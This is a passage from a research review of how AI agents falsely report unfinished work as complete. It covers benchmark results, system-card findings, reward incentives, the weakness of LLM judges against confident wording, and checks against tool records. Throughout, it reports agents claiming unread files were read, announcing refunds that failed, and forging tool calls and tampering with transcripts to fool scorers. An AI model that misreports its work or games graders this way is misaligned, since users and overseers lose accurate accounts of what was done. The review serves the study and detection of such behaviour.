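Counting omissions changes the ranking substantially. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but its misleading share rises to 75.6% when omissions are included, close to that of Claude Fable 5. The 52.8% total for explicit claims is more reliable than the total that includes omissions, because an agent that skipped files and says it read them all has made a false claim whatever the user wanted. An omission misleads only a reader who expects a full reading, and a one-page brief on a service's main risks may not require one. Still, the prompt asked the agents to describe their scope,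 so an agent that did not mention unread files left out information the user had requested.

### How the measurement affects these figures

A file counts as touched if the agent read even one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of their lines, and the run still counted as complete. Under a stricter definition, more runs would count as incomplete, and probably more claims would count as false.

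The measure is strict in one way, because a single unopened document out of 519 makes a run incomplete. But near misses don't seem to explain the result, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

The judge's verdicts can also vary between reruns, so Smyth and colleagues had it score all 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them, and resampling these verdicts put the misleading share between 80.5% and 81.7%. In 43 of the 69 runs with mixed verdicts, the verdicts were split between an explicit claim and an omission, which doesn't affect the misleading share because it counts both.

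Tiwari showed that judges can give repeatable verdicts that are wrong. This judge has an easier task than most, though, because it already knows which files the agent left untouched and only has to interpret what the agent said about its scope. The judge comes from the same family as three of the tested models, which could favour them. But Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could count against those models. Small differences between developers therefore deserve little weight.

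The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. All five scenarios involve reading files, and none requires an action such as issuing a refund. Smyth and colleagues also designed the scenarios to demand thoroughness, after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. The 80.4% figure is for unfinished reviews on long, tedious tasks and should not be applied to agents in general.

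### The link to missed defects

An unread file may contain nothing important, so Smyth and colleagues tested whether the gaps mattered by checking which planted defects each final report identified. They had already confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they had repaired the defect.

| Type of run | Defects missed | Share |
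|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Explicit false claim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, probably because they read less. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others.

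Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but a larger share of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to find, so this doesn't show that honesty makes reviews worse. It does show why the quality of the work and the honesty of the report need separate scores. A user who is told that 113 proofs are unread can have someone read them, but will probably stop looking if told that the review is complete.

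### When subagents do the reading

Delegation could help, because several subagents can split a long reading list. It also adds a step where a false claim can enter, since the main agent may have only the subagents' reports to work from. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues had six Claude and GPT models repeat the five scenarios. The prompt required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

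Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, but a user who knew that a review was incomplete would have less reason to believe a report that mentioned no gap.

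The share may be higher because the remaining gaps lay in the subagents' work and the main agent repeated their accounts. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment did not test this explanation. An agent can avoid the problem. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 delegated part of the reading to a subagent, then checked the subagent's main findings against the files before reporting them.

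### Skipped calls and ignored results in ToolFailBench

OverclaimBench covers skipped reading, while *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests more directly whether models call a tool they need and use what it returns. It has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. For example, if the tool returns an altered share price and the model gives the familiar one, the answer didn't come from the tool.

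A rule-based program and two language-model judges labelled each response, and the majority decided. These are the results on the questions that require a tool, for five of the 19 models on the main leaderboard:

| Model | Never called a tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Used the tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
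| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

Most of the 19 models failed mainly by not calling the tool. Models rarely invented data after a real call, with a rate of 2.4% or less for every model. This may partly reflect the format, because each task has a single question and the model answers immediately after receiving the result. In a long agent run, a model has more chances to lose track of what a tool returned.

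A model that skips a tool call and answers from memory is probably wrong, but it misreports its work only if it implies that it looked the answer up. Soni's labels don't record whether a model implied this, but he describes two small models outside the main ranking, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, that made no valid tool calls on these questions but sometimes introduced their answers with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The software that extracts tool calls may have missed some of Mistral's. The prompt's required format for the final answer may also have encouraged the models to write as though a tool had supplied the data.

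### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model. Recent cards treat false completion claims as a problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding work.

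OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tasks, but that absolute rates remain low. The card also recommends that users supervise the model on long coding tasks, as the news site Transformer noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Exceeding the user's intent is a different fault from reporting unfinished work as done, but both are reasons not to rely on the final report alone.

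Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, but also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The card has separate tests for uncritically reporting flawed results and for "lazy investigation". Either behaviour could lead a model to falsely claim that it completed a task.

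Progress between models has not been steady. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, records large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding is about cases where the model is told to assert something it knows is false, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 makes more false completion claims without being told to.

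The cards and OverclaimBench don't necessarily conflict, because their rates have different denominators. Suppose an agent leaves a review incomplete in 1% of its runs and misreports 80% of those reviews. Then 0.8% of all its runs contain such a misreport, which a developer could fairly call a low rate. A user who assigns long reviews would see these misreports much more often.

### Does training reward the appearance of success?

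The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward false claims of finished work. In this kind of training, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell whether the work was done, a false claim gets the same reward as finished work and takes less effort.

Suppose an agent has failed a task and can either admit it or claim success. Success is worth 1 point, the grader passes a false claim with probability *f*, and admitting failure earns *a* points. Claiming success then earns *f* points on average, which is the better option whenever *f* is greater than *a*. If the grader passes 40% of false claims, admitting failure must earn at least 0.4 points to remove the incentive to make one. If admitting failure earns nothing, any *f* above zero favours the false claim. But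 if *a* is too high, the model can collect most of the reward by giving up on tasks it could have finished.

OpenAI provides the most direct support for this explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This account comes from the people who trained the model, but it concerns one developer and is not a controlled experiment.

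The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. Determining how much this training helped would also require a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it.

Optimizing for a grader can also make a model's language more convincing without improving its work. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at persuading the raters but not correspondingly more accurate. Yang and colleagues describe a closer parallel in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores but did not make the predictions more accurate.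 Because Qwen-AgentWorld was simulating tools rather than reporting on its own work, this result supports the mechanism but does not show that the same thing happened to the agents in OverclaimBench.

Smyth and colleagues also point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. This shows that agents can target the grader, but not which part of their training led them to do so.

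### Other explanations

A model may make false claims even if its grader never rewarded them. Its training tasks may have been so easy that it always did the work it reported. Training would then never have taught it the difference between doing the work and saying it was done, and false claims would appear only on longer tasks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In OverclaimBench, simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. That finding fits goal misgeneralization, but it also fits the theory that flawed graders rewarded false claims, since a false claim saves more effort when the work is tedious.

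Training on short tasks may also teach agents to stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which agents stopped prematurely or left many of their allowed tool calls unused. This could explain why so many files went unread, but stopping early doesn't prevent an agent from reporting that it did so.

Another possibility is that the model describes what it expects to find instead of what is there. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to approve the file. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. In Soni's tests, models ignored tool results most often in finance, where they may favor familiar share prices and company valuations over the tool's answer. The median rate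 was 12.2% in finance, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Expectation could explain how a model misreports a file it has opened, but it is a weaker explanation for why an agent would claim to have read 239 files it never opened.

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Within both the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead once they had left a review incomplete.

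OverclaimBench did not test any of these explanations, because it only observed models after training. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks each claim against the tool record. If the first model made more false claims about equally incomplete work, the difference would be due to the grader. Yang and colleagues propose similar training with feedback on individual claims, and warn that a model could learn to evade an imperfect checker. They also recommend including reports that hedge too much, since a model that loses points only for false claims can protect its score by leaving out work it did.

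## Why judges pass runs that falsely claim completion

When an agent writes "your refund has been issued" after a failed refund call, the trace contains both the false claim and the error message that contradicts it. A judge that reads the whole trace has enough information to fail the run, but it may accept the false claim and pass the run. The main evidence on how often this happens comes from Advani's 2026 workshop paper on customer-service agents, which measured how often agents claim success after failing and how well five judges distinguish those runs from real successes.

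### How the study labelled runs

Advani collected 9,876 agent runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, in which agents handle requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agents used eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's state check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

A program then sorted the failed runs by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. One list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The other contains admissions, hand-offs and requests for confirmation, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a "false success" if its closing message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

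The refund run would count as a false success if the agent wrote "Your refund has been issued". The honest version, "the refund did not go through, and I have passed your case to a colleague", matches neither list, so a run with that message would count as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
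| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The 616 false successes make up 6.2% of all runs and about 10% of the runs in the airline and retail domains.

The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer there can also use tools and check whether the agent's fix worked, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain with such a customer and has just 15 false successes. The phrase lists could also have missed some telecom cases, since many of the phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders. But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the rate would be only 21%.

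The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The written reasoning in Qwen's false successes tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

### When the label is wrong

A run is labelled a false success when it fails the state check and the agent uses confident wording, but neither shows that the claimed action never happened. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway and writes "your reservation has been cancelled". The run fails the state check because the booking should still exist, and the agent's message matches "has been" on the phrase list. The run therefore counts as a false success, even though the agent's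 statement is true and its mistake was breaking the policy.

A run can also fail because of something the closing message does not mention. According to documentation hosted by UK Government BEIS for a version of the benchmark, an airline task may require the agent to give the user certain information as well as make certain tool calls. An agent that issues a refund but omits this information could fail the task even though it truthfully reports the refund.

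Advani had human annotators classify 200 of the failed runs, 100 that the program had labelled false successes and 100 that it had labelled honest failures. The annotators agreed with the program on 91.5% of the runs and confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes. They were classifying the agent's closing behaviour, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the phrase lists sort messages well than that the claimed actions were missing from the database.

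The benchmark itself may also be wrong about some runs. *SABER* (2025) audited the original tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. Some retail tasks told the customer to pay "with the credit card" when the account had several. A Princeton University benchmark page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. That count does not transfer directly to tau2-bench, but Sierra, which maintains both benchmarks, reports in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement that it has since fixed incorrect expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Nearly every agent fails a task with a wrong answer key, so faulty tasks can make up a much larger share of the failed runs than of the tasks.

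### How the five judges performed

To test the judges, Advani drew a smaller set of 295 runs. The paper describes it as roughly 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures, although those counts add up to 305. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all run at temperature zero. Each had to answer whether the agent had completed the user's task and state its confidence.

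The study varied what the judges saw and what they had to do:

- **Full trace:** the whole conversation with all tool calls and results.
- **No closing:** the same trace without the agent's closing message.
- **Checklist:** the full trace with five things to verify first, such as whether the tool results indicated success.
- **No agent prose:** only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.
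- **Turn by turn:** the full trace with an instruction to go through it one turn at a time.
- **Specification:** the full trace and the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions. Only three judges took this test.

The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
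|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing | 0.640 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Specification | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – | – |

The best result, 0.640, is much closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. With about 95 false and 105 true successes, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.72. Many of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret.

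Advani also calculated what share of the false successes a developer would find by reviewing only the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspect. Those runs contained 13% of the false successes. Choosing runs at random would find 10%, so the judge barely helped. Even a perfect ranking would have found only about 21%, because nearly half of the runs in this comparison were false successes.

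The results with the specification are the most surprising, because those judges were given the actions the agent should have taken. Advani compares Sonnet's 0.632 in this condition with its 0.640 without the closing message, and concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. Comparing it with the full trace is fairer, because the specification was added to that trace. The gains were still small, at 0.056 for Sonnet and 0.041 for GPT-4o, and Llama did not improve.

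Label errors probably lowered all of these scores. If a share *e* of the labelled false successes look exactly like true ones, a perfect judge can do no better than chance on them, so its AUROC is 1 − *e*/2. It would still score 0.75 if half of these labels were wrong. For label errors alone to reduce its score to 0.64, 72% of them would have to be wrong, which seems unlikely given the human annotation.

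The reply format may also have made the judges less accurate. The system prompt allowed only a single line with the verdict and the confidence. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama therefore could not write out a comparison of the agent's claims with the tool results before answering, and the turn-by-turn instruction conflicted with the required format. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they reply, did no better.

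The judges may also have lacked some of the evidence. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters for the study's word-frequency detectors, and the paper does not specify whether the judges received the full results.

### The case for confident wording

Advani attributes the low scores to confident language. When an agent writes that a refund "has been successfully processed", the judge treats the sentence as evidence that the refund happened. In support, Advani reports that GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama rated traces containing completion phrases as more complete than traces containing admissions of failure, by an average of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Advani says this gap is independent of the actual outcome.

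The gap alone does not show that wording influences the judge, because the confidently worded group also contains the true successes. If all 105 true successes and all 95 false ones contained completion phrases, and all 105 honest failures contained admissions, a perfect judge would rate 105 of the 200 confident traces as complete and none of the honest failures. Its gap would be 105/200, or 0.525, which is larger than any gap in the study, even though wording did not affect its verdicts.

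Comparing false successes with honest failures is more informative, because every run in both groups failed the state check. A perfect judge of completion would rate them all as incomplete, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. For all five judges under the first five prompts, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. This means that, given one run of each kind, the judge found the honest failure more suspect 70 to 82% of the time.

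A developer who investigates the runs that such a judge rates as most suspect will mostly find agents that already admitted failure. If the score were used as a training reward, it would also favour false claims.

Some of the runs that falsely claimed success may have come closer to finishing the task than other failed runs, so the judges were not necessarily reacting to the claim itself. An agent that rebooks a flight at the wrong fare has arguably done more than one that hands the customer over to a human, and a judge could reasonably give it more credit.

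### Removing and rewriting the agent's words

Removing the agent's closing message raised the average AUROC of the five judges only from 0.529 to 0.560, and removing everything the agent wrote to the customer raised it only to 0.545. These small gains suggest that the closing message was not what misled the judges.

Even when the judges saw none of the agent's prose, they still gave false successes more credit than honest failures. The AUROC for false successes against honest failures stayed at or below 0.30. The judges could not read the false claims, so something else in the traces must have contributed. A hand-off to a human usually appears as a tool call, which would remain visible. A customer who believed the agent may also have thanked it, and that message could remain in the prompt. The study did not test either possibility.

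A small experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the effect of wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund as it requires manual approval" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." Among the 45 runs whose original messages contained explicit admissions, GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed its verdict on 11 (24%, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 39%).

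Confident wording therefore seems to sway some verdicts, but most did not change. The experiment had no control in which GPT-4o rewrote the message but kept the admission, so some verdicts might have changed with any rewording. More generally, judges can trust an agent's statements over the trace. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note about the outcome reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts by judges that could inspect the evidence themselves. A note placed among the agent's own messages still had about half the usual effect.

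### Judges that check the actions but not the claim

A judge may also pass a false claim because it never compares the claim with the record. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, for example, the judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw the whole trace and had instructions to check each step. It flagged all 200 runs with a fault that left the agent's reply unchanged, such as a skipped eligibility check, and none of 100 correct runs.

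The same judge usually missed an invented statement at the end of the reply when the run had no other fault. Mohammadi added one of four such sentences to otherwise correct runs, and the judge flagged only nine of 50. It caught an apology with a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the tool results. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its rationale and accepted it.

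Missing actions may be harder to detect than failed ones. A failed refund call leaves an error message in the trace, but if the agent never made the call, the judge has to work out that it should have. Mohammadi let a real agent handle 60 cases, and rule-based checks found faults in 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged only six of them. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read as though the case were resolved. When Mohammadi cut runs short artificially and ended them with a holding message, the same judge flagged 44 of 50.

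This small test used one small model as both the agent and the judge. It does suggest, however, that judges may find an agent's own false claims harder to detect than artificial faults, because the agent writes an ending that fits what it left undone.

### The AppWorld comparison

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the labels do not depend on phrase lists. A run counts as a false success if the agent wrote "success" but the run failed the benchmark's tests.

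Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that had no status. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these high rates may not apply to current agents.

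The judge test used 200 failed runs, of which 100 were false successes and 100 were honest failures. A perfect judge that answered "not completed" every time with equal confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair would be tied, and so would a useless judge that always answered "completed" with equal confidence. The best AUROC in the test, 0.537 for GPT-4o with a checklist, is therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-4o can recognize a failed run, though Advani presents it as further evidence that judges fail.

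Sonnet's scores were further from 0.5, ranging from 0.368 to 0.274, so it rated the honest failures as more suspect. But the judges saw only the names of the calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, without the arguments or the returned data, so they could not see which status the agent had written. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to place the same order, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion.

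Advani suggests that the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. On the easiest tasks, however, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37, so a preference for long sequences would have made the judges more suspicious of the false successes.

A better test would compare the false successes with true ones, as the tau2-bench part of the study does. The two agent designs produced about 590 true successes that could have been used for this comparison. Without it, only the tau2-bench results are useful evidence about how well judges detect false claims.

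### Why other benchmarks report higher accuracy

An AUROC of 0.64 is well below the 89.4% balanced accuracy that GPT-5.4 had on coding traces in RuVerBench. The two measures are roughly comparable, because a judge that returns only pass or fail has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy. Much of the difference probably comes from which runs were judged, what the judge was asked and what evidence it was given.

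The choice of runs can have a large effect even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge fails 95% of honest failures, 50% of ambiguous ones and 25% of false successes, and correctly passes 90% of true successes. With the mix of failures that Advani found in each domain, it would score as follows:

| Runs in the test | Failed runs that the judge fails | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All telecom runs | 85% | 87% |
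| All airline runs | 56% | 73% |
| All retail runs | 51% | 70% |
| Only false and true successes | 25% | 57.5% |

The judge's 87% in telecom looks good because most failing agents there report that they failed. A developer who relied on that figure would not learn that the judge passes three-quarters of the runs that falsely claim success.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs of agents operating phone apps, including a broad mix of failures. Human annotators labelled 53% of the runs successful. Depending on the model and the method, the judges agreed with the human labels on 76 to 91% of the runs. The study doesn't report separate results for runs in which the agent falsely claimed success, so the judges could still have passed many of those.

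These judges also had different evidence. Most worked mainly from screenshots, which show the app's state independently of the agent's account. In a test with three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 points for GPT-5-mini and did not change it for a Qwen model.

With Qwen as the judge, at least four of five methods made the same mistake on 78 runs, and 71 of these were false passes. Most often, the judge had accepted a partly finished task or overlooked a requirement, such as finding the "nearest" parking lot. Confident language had little to do with these remaining false passes. GPT-5-mini more often made the opposite error, and in 30 of its 48 shared mistakes it marked successful runs as failures.

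Researchers may also leave out cases that a judge cannot decide from its evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, GPT-6 Astra judged runs from the last camera images. It rejected many true completions on six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in an image, such as identifying an acid, so the researchers excluded those tasks. On the remaining 23 tasks, the judge confirmed 95.4% of one agent's true completions and 98.7% of another's. The exclusion makes sense for measuring failures that are visible in an image, but a developer whose tasks include similar cases can expect lower accuracy.

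The question a judge is asked also matters. A RuVerBench criterion covers one thing to check, and the judge that Smyth and colleagues used only had to classify a report's statements about its coverage. Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task was complete. AgentJudgeBench contains no false completion claims for judges to detect.

Mohammadi showed a judge the same traces with different instructions to test how the question affected its verdicts. Some of the faults in these traces left the reply unchanged. When the judge had to check each step, it flagged every run with such a fault and none of the matching correct runs. When it had to consider only whether the reply gave any reason to suspect a fault, the difference between the two flag rates fell from 100 percentage points to 69. The change in instructions alone therefore made the judge miss about three in ten of these faults.

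### Do newer judges do better?

The judges in Advani's study are now old. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025 and the other four from between May 2024 and January 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also scored highest under every prompt, so newer models might do better still. Nobody appears to have repeated the tau2-bench test with judges released in 2026.

The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested GPT-6 Astra on 409 work reports by coding agents. They gave the model each report, the record of the work that preceded it, and a plain request to find unfaithful claims. The model found 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones. In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The model found no clear problem with that description.

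When the same model followed a more detailed procedure, checking the report claim by claim for known types of error, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the faithful ones. The model could therefore detect many of the errors it missed after the plain request. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the plain request did not require a verdict on every claim, and any unfaithful claim the model did not mention counted as a miss.

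These figures are not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.640, because the test used coding reports instead of customer-service runs and because some of its unfaithful claims are not false claims of completion. But GPT-6 Astra still missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims after a plain request, even though it is far more capable than any of Advani's judges.

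## Checking completion claims against tool records and system state

A program could check much of what judges miss in false completion claims, such as whether the refund call returned an error. A developer can therefore run these checks first and leave the judge only the questions that need interpretation. Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the deciding fact. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a judge given only text cannot observe what a code patch does when it runs, so its verdict may rest on prior assumptions.

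### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Extract each claim from the final report, and add any outcome that the task required but the report doesn't mention.
2. For each claim, find the tool call that would have made it true.
3. Check the call's arguments and what it returned.
4. Read the system state with a program that doesn't depend on the agent.
5. Give the judge these findings, and ask it only about the criteria they leave open.

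Suppose the refund agent had written a longer message: "I found order 1042. Your $240 refund has been issued. Refunds take up to five days."

| Claim | Tool call it needs | What the call returned | System state | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found order 1042 | Order lookup | The order | The order exists | true |
| The agent issued a $240 refund | Refund call for order 1042 | An error | No refund | false |
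| Refunds take up to five days | None | – | – | The judge compares it with the shop's policy |

The database contains no refund, so the run fails the refund criterion before a judge reads anything. The judge still decides whether the agent told the customer the truth, but with that fact now in its prompt.

Step 1 usually needs a language model because agents write their reports in free text, and any claim the model misses goes unchecked. Requiring the agent to end its report with a list of its actions and their transaction numbers would reduce this risk. The items to check should also include the task's required outcomes, because otherwise an agent that did nothing and claimed nothing would pass.

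A successful call is not enough for steps 2 and 3. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents copied files between storage sites, and some gave a site's display name where the service needed its internal identifier. The service accepted the call, but no file arrived. In a coding session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. But the page's searches still set the limit to 100, which overrode the new default.

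A test result supports a completion claim only if the agent changed nothing relevant after the test. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and edit other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports contained claims that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. Six of these came from tasks to create a new agent. In four of the six, the builder claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, so a developer with little time can concentrate on claims of success.

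For step 4, the agent must not be able to influence the check. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, adds its grading scripts to the agent's environment only after the agent has stopped. It then combines the trace with a snapshot of the final state and the outside services' logs of the requests they received.

### When no state is readable

A developer often can't read the state, for example because it belongs to a bank or another company. The next best evidence is the service's own log, followed by a confirmation in the tool's reply. If neither exists, the result should be "unverified", not a pass or a fail. Orzechowski and colleagues use such a verdict, "NotDetermined", taken from an older standard for service agreements. In their system, a failed attempt to read the state never counts as success.

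An unverified run may still have succeeded. If a refund call times out, the payment system may have issued the refund before the connection dropped. An agent that tries again could then pay the customer twice, and one that announces a refund is guessing. The agent should report that it could not confirm the refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) counts certified completions, hand-offs and unresolved runs separately, because a goal can be met even when no evidence is available to certify it.

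The developer should also publish the number of unverified runs. If 70 of 100 runs succeeded, 20 failed and 10 are unverified, the success rate lies between 70% and 80%. Leaving out the 10 would give about 78%, which assumes that unverified runs succeed as often as verified ones.

Checks that rely only on tool replies also inherit any ambiguity in those replies. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents given misleadingly worded tool outputs overclaimed in 62 to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error. Clearer wording reduced the rate to between 0 and 20% for three of the four error types, but the fourth stayed at 94%. In that type, the user wanted a scan ID, the tool output contained only a document ID, and the agent presented the document ID as the scan ID. A program that only checks whether the ID occurs in the tool output would accept that answer.

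### Five rules for accepting "done"

Orzechowski and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence on the same runs. Agents based on seven models had 30 seconds either to copy a file to a named site or to delete a file from every site. The storage service was live, and changes took time to spread between its sites. The researchers recorded 56 attempts at each task, then worked out which attempts each of five rules would have accepted.

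| Rule for accepting a run | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is done | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No call or service reports a problem | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A judge passes the trace and final answer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One state read when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated state reads until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

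The researchers used the last rule to define success, so it can't be wrong in this comparison. The differences between the other four rules are still informative.

The absence of errors was weak evidence of completion. When the researchers added a 35-second delay to file transfers, no copy could arrive on time, yet the second rule accepted 47 of 56 attempts. Agents falsely reported a finished copy 21 times, and 20 of those reports came after the agent had read something back to check its work. In six cases the agent saw that nothing had arrived and claimed success anyway. In five it took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof of arrival, and in four it read the total size of the parent folder instead of the size of the file. Most of the other false reports concerned copies that arrived after the deadline.

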